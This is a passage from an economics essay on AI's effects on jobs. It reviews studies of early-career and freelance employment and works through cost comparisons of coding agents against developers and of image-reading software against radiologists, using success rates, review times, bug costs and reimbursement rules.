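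Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested rival explanations. Between 2015 and 2021, adopters' junior employment reacted to surprise changes in interest rates about as much as other firms' did. This is only weak evidence against interest rates as the cause, because nothing in those years resembled the rate rises of 2022 and 2023. Adopters' junior employment also hadn't grown unusually fast beforehand, as it should have if they were undoing a hiring boom. The timing is still odd, because junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of the eventual adopters had posted their first AI job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on expectations. A separate comparison around each firm's first AI job advertisement shows an 8% fall in junior employment after two years and no decline beforehand.

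Results from Denmark were different. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked the replies to official monthly records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two years later, they could rule out average effects above 2% on earnings or hours. Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day showed no gain either.

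Early-career employment also fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. According to the estimates, adoption reduced young workers' share of jobs, which was about 8%, by at most a third of a percentage point. Even a reduction of that size would explain less than a quarter of Denmark's decline. An effect as large as the American decline would probably have been detected.

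The studies may disagree because they measure different kinds of AI adoption. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged employees to use chatbots, which can mean little more than sending a memo, whereas an American firm that recruits someone to install AI has probably committed substantial money to it. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long jobs. Neither method would detect a firm that hadn't yet adopted AI but had stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them.

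In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the movers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. The effect was strongest in IT support and absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of formal education. If chatbots let people enter skilled work with less training, the newcomers gain, and the wage premium for people who trained longer should tend to fall.

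The most recent test, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), covers graduates as a whole. It uses the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate and focuses on the summer of 2026, perhaps the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the result. This finding is more consistent with the payroll study than it seems, because young people who can't get a job exposed to AI often take another one and would then count as employed.

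### Freelance writing and translation

Freelance markets react faster, since clients can switch to software between jobs. Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied more than three million job ads on a freelancing platform from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% lower than expected. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that ads for writing fell by about 30% within eight months, relative to ads for manual work.

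Freelancers' own incomes fell much less. On the platform Upwork, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that people in the affected occupations won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. These were short-run results for people already on the platform, who may have taken work that would otherwise have gone to newcomers. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best-rated may have lost the most. In the payroll data, by contrast, experience seems to protect people, perhaps because experienced employees know things about the firm that a client would never ask a freelancer to learn.

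Translators have been losing work to software for years. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions by how much people used Google Translate, and estimated that it reduced the number of new translator jobs in the country by about 28,000 between 2010 and 2023. Freelancers feel such a change with their next commission, while a salaried translator's pay may not change until the next review or job move.

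## Two comparisons worked from start to finish

Wage data describe groups of workers, but employers have to decide about particular tasks. Software development and radiology are good cases for trying the whole procedure because people have expected AI to take over both, and it has so far changed them very differently.

### A four-hour software change

Take a change to an existing program that a skilled developer finishes in four hours. The unit is one accepted change.

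The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Adding 25% of salary for payroll taxes and benefits, plus the $36,500 assumed earlier for a desk, software and a share of a manager's time, brings the annual cost to about $206,000. Over 1,350 productive hours, that is $153 an hour.

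A colleague then reviews the change. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). If they spend the rest of their productive time making changes, a four-hour change gets between 37 minutes and an hour of review, and the calculation uses an hour. As before, one change in ten fails review, and fixing it takes a fifth of the original time plus another review. The developer's change therefore takes 5.2 hours and costs $795.

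The best evidence for the agent's success rate is OpenAI's estimate for its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, compared with the 46% mentioned earlier for two-to-four-hour tasks. A four-hour change falls on the border between these ranges, so 40% seems fair. It may be a little low, because an attempt that needs help isn't always wasted. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

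The price of an attempt is based on *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026), which simulates teams of developers and agents. In the simulation, the tokens for a feature that takes a mid-level developer two hours cost $2.28, $3.80 or $7.60, depending on which of three Claude models writes it. Doubling the number of steps nearly tripled the cost in the earlier token example, so a four-hour change with twice as many steps would cost between $6 and $21. The calculation uses $20, including the computer time for tests.

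Explaining the change to the agent takes half an hour, and automatic tests catch four of every five bad attempts before anyone reads them. The firm spreads the $15,000 it spends on adopting and checking new model versions over the 1,000 such changes it makes each year. If the agent fails, a developer does the work from the beginning, because repeated tries help much less than expected.

| Per accepted change | Price to the employer | Resource cost |
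|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, 5.2 hours | $795 | $431 |
| Explaining the change to the agent | $76 | $41 |
| One attempt | $20 | $21 |
| Reviewing attempts that pass the tests | $80 | $43 |
| Adopting and checking model versions | $15 | $15 |
| Developer's work when the agent fails (60%) | $477 | $259 |
| Agent first, total | $668 | $379 |

Trying the agent first saves the employer $127, or 16%. It saves society $52, or 12%.

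The resource column starts with the $47,000 that a typical American earns after stopping at high school, plus a quarter for benefits, the $16,700 yearly charge for a degree and the same $36,500 of overheads. The total comes to $83 per productive hour. This is a minimum, because someone able to become a developer would probably earn more than $47,000 without the degree. The agent's $20 becomes about $21 because Anthropic's operating expenses, which include training costs, were about 3% higher than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

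In both columns, trying the agent first saves an average of 64 minutes of a developer's time and costs $35 for tokens and integration. It therefore saves money whenever an hour of the developer's time costs more than about $33. Developers' pay is the best-measured number in the calculation, but it hardly affects whether trying the agent first is worthwhile.

### What would reverse the result

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the value at which the agent stops being the cheaper first choice.

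| Input | Value used | Reverses at employer's prices | Reverses at resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | below 21% | below 26% |
| Time to review the agent's change | 1 hour | above 2.6 hours | above 2.2 hours |
| Time to explain the change | 30 minutes | above 80 minutes | above 68 minutes |
| Price of one attempt | $20 | above $147 | above $73 |
| Time before moving to a new model version | 16 months | under 7 weeks | under 15 weeks |
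| Changes per year | 1,000 | below 106 | below 223 |

The success rate is the input most likely to change the answer. In March 2026, by the same OpenAI estimates, agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. At 18%, between those two rates, trying the agent first would have cost $816, or $21 more than giving the change straight to a developer. The cheaper option may therefore have changed within seven months, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so not all of the rise is better performance. The answer can also still differ between kinds of work. On inference code, the agents' 25% success rate is just high enough for trying the agent first to save an employer money, but slightly too low for it to save society money.

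Each extra percentage point of success is worth $6.73 to the employer, so a cheaper agent that fails more often can cost more overall. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compared four set-ups on 300 short tasks. The cheapest cost 10 cents a task and solved 66%, while the most successful cost 52 cents and solved 77%. If that gap carried over to four-hour changes, the extra 42 cents would save $74. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on answering questions about code and writing tests, found a similar pattern, with pass rates rising from 15% at about 35 cents a task to 40% at $1.90.

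For the same reason, falling token prices matter less than they seem to. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the cheapest way to solve 60% of one coding benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. If tokens became free, the employer in this example would save another $20 a change.

The $20 could also be too low. Many real jobs probably cost far more, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October, enough for 120 of these attempts.

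A model's lifetime affects the buyer mostly through the work of switching to a new version. A firm that switched every 12 weeks to stay at the frontier would still save money at employer's prices, but at resource cost it would lose about $20 a change, unless the newer versions succeeded more often. Lifetime also matters to the developer. If serving the model costs 15% of its price, only $3 of the $21 is inference, and the other $18 pays for training, research and staff. If versions earned money for half as long and that entire $18 doubled, society's saving would shrink from $52 to about $35.

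The result reverses for small firms because they make fewer changes. A hundred four-hour changes a year is less than half of one developer's work, so a firm with that volume should probably use whatever agent comes with its existing software and skip the careful testing.

### The bugs that get through

The table leaves out errors that nobody catches before release, and Herbold's simulation suggests they may be the largest cost. In most of its 432 scenarios, bugs that reached users cost more than the developers or the agents. The cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Teams with the most capable agents were usually cheaper than teams without agents, but weak agents gave no consistent advantage.

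The employer saves $127 per change, but only 40% of changes end up being the agent's work. The saving therefore disappears if the expected losses from each of those changes are $318 higher than from a developer's change. Herbold assumes that a bug that breaks a feature costs a small web business $25,000, a security bug $48,000 and a minor bug about $100. With Herbold's mix of severities, the average escaped bug costs $14,400, so the agent loses its advantage if its accepted changes let through about two more bugs per hundred than a developer's do. In a large enterprise, the same calculation gives an average cost of about $200,000 per escaped bug, and the agent loses its advantage at between one and two extra bugs per thousand accepted changes.

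It isn't clear whether developers or agents make more bugs. Herbold assumes 12 bugs per hundred features for a mid-level developer and between 3 and 20 for agents. The agents' figures count every failure on a coding benchmark as one bug, which Herbold calls optimistic. The loss figures don't seem very reliable either. They look too high, since few broken features take a whole business offline for an hour.

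On the numbers used here, *The End of Code Review* is premature in arguing that human review already costs more than it is worth. After the tests, 23% of the attempts that reach a reviewer are still bad. If the reviewer catches 80% of those, an hour of review pays for itself once a bad change costs more than about $830, roughly the price of doing the change properly. If agents got 95% of changes right, that threshold would rise to about $18,000.

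The measured inputs are developers' pay, which comes from a large official survey, token prices, and high-school leavers' earnings. The success rate, the review time, the number of tokens and the cost of a degree are estimates, each based on data from a slightly different setting. The success rate is especially doubtful because it describes AI researchers using their own company's agents. The half-hour of explaining, the cost of adopting new versions, the overheads, the share of bad attempts that tests stop and the cost of an escaped bug are guesses. An employer could replace most of these guesses with measurements by keeping records for a month.

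### A radiologist and image-reading software

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In the United States, their training takes at least 13 years after high school: four years of college, four of medical school, one of general hospital work and four of residency (supervised training in the specialty). Most then train for another year in a narrower field. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. Another figure for the same year is $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

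Software that reads scans has been good and cheap for years. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It is free and runs on one consumer graphics chip. Slashdot's summary of the article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 radiology AI products by 2025. That year, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology residency places, and A Learning Day's *AI isn’t replacing radiologists* (2025) quotes Mousa's finding that vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

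The natural unit is one scan with a signed report. The number of scans each radiologist reads can be roughly estimated from market figures. The software company Rad AI expects its products to cover 20% of the American market, or more than 80 million scans a year (Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026)), which implies a total of about 400 million. Divided among roughly 40,000 practicing radiologists, that is about 10,000 scans each a year. Adding an assumed $79,000 for benefits and malpractice insurance to the $571,000 salary gives an annual cost of $650,000 per radiologist, or about $65 a scan.

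Radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, by Mousa's figures. The rest goes on talking to patients, teaching and administration. So reading costs $23 a scan, and that is the most a hospital could save if software did all of it. (The list includes teaching, so the 36% probably describes university hospitals better than private practices.)

The potential saving is much smaller at resource cost. Training a British consultant, such as a radiologist, costs about £76,000 (roughly $100,000) for each year of work. Adding the same $47,000 of untrained pay, plus benefits, gives about $159,000 a year, or $16 a scan, of which reading is $6. This is again a minimum, since people who get through medical school would earn well in other jobs. Still, it suggests that much of the $65 reflects scarcity, and that training more radiologists would be a fairly cheap way to read more scans.

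### Software that reads alone

Suppose software costs $2 a scan and no doctor looks at the image, which saves the hospital $21 a scan. Suppose also that 2% of scans contain a serious finding, that radiologists miss 10% of these, and that each miss costs $50,000 in harm and compensation. These figures are invented but not unreasonable. Out of 10,000 scans, radiologists miss 20 findings. The savings would cover about four more misses, so the software breaks even if it finds about 88% of serious findings, compared with 90% for radiologists.

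That looks achievable at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but Mousa reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at other hospitals, because scanners and patients differ. If the software then missed 30% of findings, the extra harm would come to $200 a scan, nearly ten times the saving. A hospital considering the software would need to test it on its own scans, and repeat the test whenever it bought a new scanner.

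Most products can't read scans alone. They look for one finding on one kind of scan, as a radiologist points out in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, while a scan of the abdomen can show disease in many organs. If software checks a chest X-ray only for pneumonia, somebody still has to look for the tumour, the broken rib and the misplaced tube, so the software saves almost no reading time.

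Law and payment rules also give hospitals reasons to keep radiologists. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays one fee for taking the scan and another for a doctor's written interpretation, so a hospital that dropped the doctor would lose the second fee. Federal law also requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The doctor who signs a report is responsible for its mistakes, and if nobody signs, the hospital or the software company is responsible instead. AuntMinnie's contributor argues that this transfer of risk is the real cost of replacing radiologists, whose salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. The contributor, a radiologist, has an interest in that conclusion, but the low percentage does explain why hospital managers aren't in a hurry to replace them.

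### Software that helps

Software that assists a radiologist has to save time or catch something the radiologist would miss. If the radiologist's time costs $6 a minute, software that costs $2 a scan has to save 20 seconds per scan to break even on time alone.

Many products do the opposite. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of the software's findings are real. If a finding is present in 2% of scans, a tool that catches 95% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans would produce 19 correct flags and 98 false ones in 1,000 scans. At a minute each, checking them would take nearly two hours and cost about $700. If the false-alarm rate rose to 30% in a new hospital, checking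 would take more than five hours.

With the $2 licence, the tool adds $2,700 to the cost of those 1,000 scans and catches about two findings that the radiologist would have missed, at roughly $1,400 each. That is excellent value for a serious disease, but the hospital pays while the patient and the insurer get most of the benefit, so it matters a great deal whether anyone reimburses the hospital. *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the data company MedScout's conclusion that payment determines which imaging AI spreads.

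In the early 2000s Medicare began to pay extra for an older kind of computer-aided detection in mammograms, and within about a decade most American screening used it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms read with and without the software and found no improvement in accuracy. Adoption is therefore weak evidence that a product works. Only 48% of radiologists use any AI today, which is one of the simpler reasons it hasn't replaced them.

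The best evidence on the other side comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, software sorted the mammograms by risk so that most needed only one reader. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that this cut the reading workload by 44% and found at least as many cancers as the usual two readings. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove.

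### Why demand stayed strong

Even software that saved a lot of time would not have left radiologists without work. If it halved reading time, the total time per scan would fall by 18%, and only 22% more scans would keep every radiologist as busy as before. If the number of scans grew 4% a year, that would take five years. When hospitals moved from film to digital images, radiologists similarly read each scan faster, and doctors ordered many more scans.

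The supply of radiologists can barely grow. If radiologists work for 30 years, a workforce of 40,000 needs about 1,330 newcomers a year to stay the same size. The record intake was 1,208, though some radiologists come by other routes, such as training abroad. Reed Smith, a law firm, attributes the shortage to residency places not keeping up with demand as the population ages and the number of scans grows.

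The newest reports show no fall in demand for radiologists. In November 2026 Siddiqui (2026), in *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis*, still described rising volumes and a shortage, and MedScout found that hospitals were buying AI to add capacity, not to replace readers. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is 600 imaging technologists short. That is weaker evidence, because technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images. Although most of these writers sell to radiology departments or work in them, a fall in demand for radiologists would be hard to hide in a market with record vacancies.

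The kind of software that sells has changed. Rad AI's products help radiologists write reports, which every scan needs, whatever it shows. If the software saved one minute on each of 80 million reports, it would free 1.3 million hours a year, the working time of about 740 radiologists. That would help, but it is fewer radiologists than enter residency in one year.

For radiology, the measured inputs are salaries, residency places and the number of cleared products. The number of scans, the number of radiologists, the 36% and the loss of accuracy between hospitals are estimates, and the scan count is based on a vendor's projection. The price of the software, the miss rates, the time to check a flag and the cost of a missed finding are guesses. Whether software should ever read scans alone depends on the cost of a missed finding, which malpractice payments understate because most patients whose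 disease a doctor misses never sue. The accuracy figures come from single-purpose products, and general models that can look at a whole scan may do better.

### Where the two cases part

The software agent attempts the whole job, so when it succeeds, it saves a developer most of an afternoon. The typical imaging product attempts a small part of the job, so the radiologist still reads the scan even when the product succeeds.

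The cost of finding out whether the work is right probably matters even more. A firm can run its tests on an agent's change within minutes and throw away most of the bad attempts before anyone reads them. No such test exists for a scan. The truth may arrive months later in a biopsy, or never, so the only available check is a person as skilled as the one the software would replace. (A developer's advantage here is smaller in systems where failures are expensive, as Herbold's bug costs suggest.)

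A software firm needs nobody's approval to accept an agent's code and keeps whatever it saves, but a hospital needs a product that regulators have cleared, a doctor's signature and an insurer willing to pay. A model that improved every three months would be of limited use to a radiologist if each improvement needed a new clearance.

Giving a coding task to an agent is also easier to undo than ending the training of radiologists. When an agent fails at a four-hour change, the firm has lost about $140 and a developer starts the work that afternoon. If American residency programmes had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the country would now lack the five cohorts that began between 2017 and 2021, perhaps 5,500 radiologists, or about one in seven. Replacing them would take until well into the 2030s.
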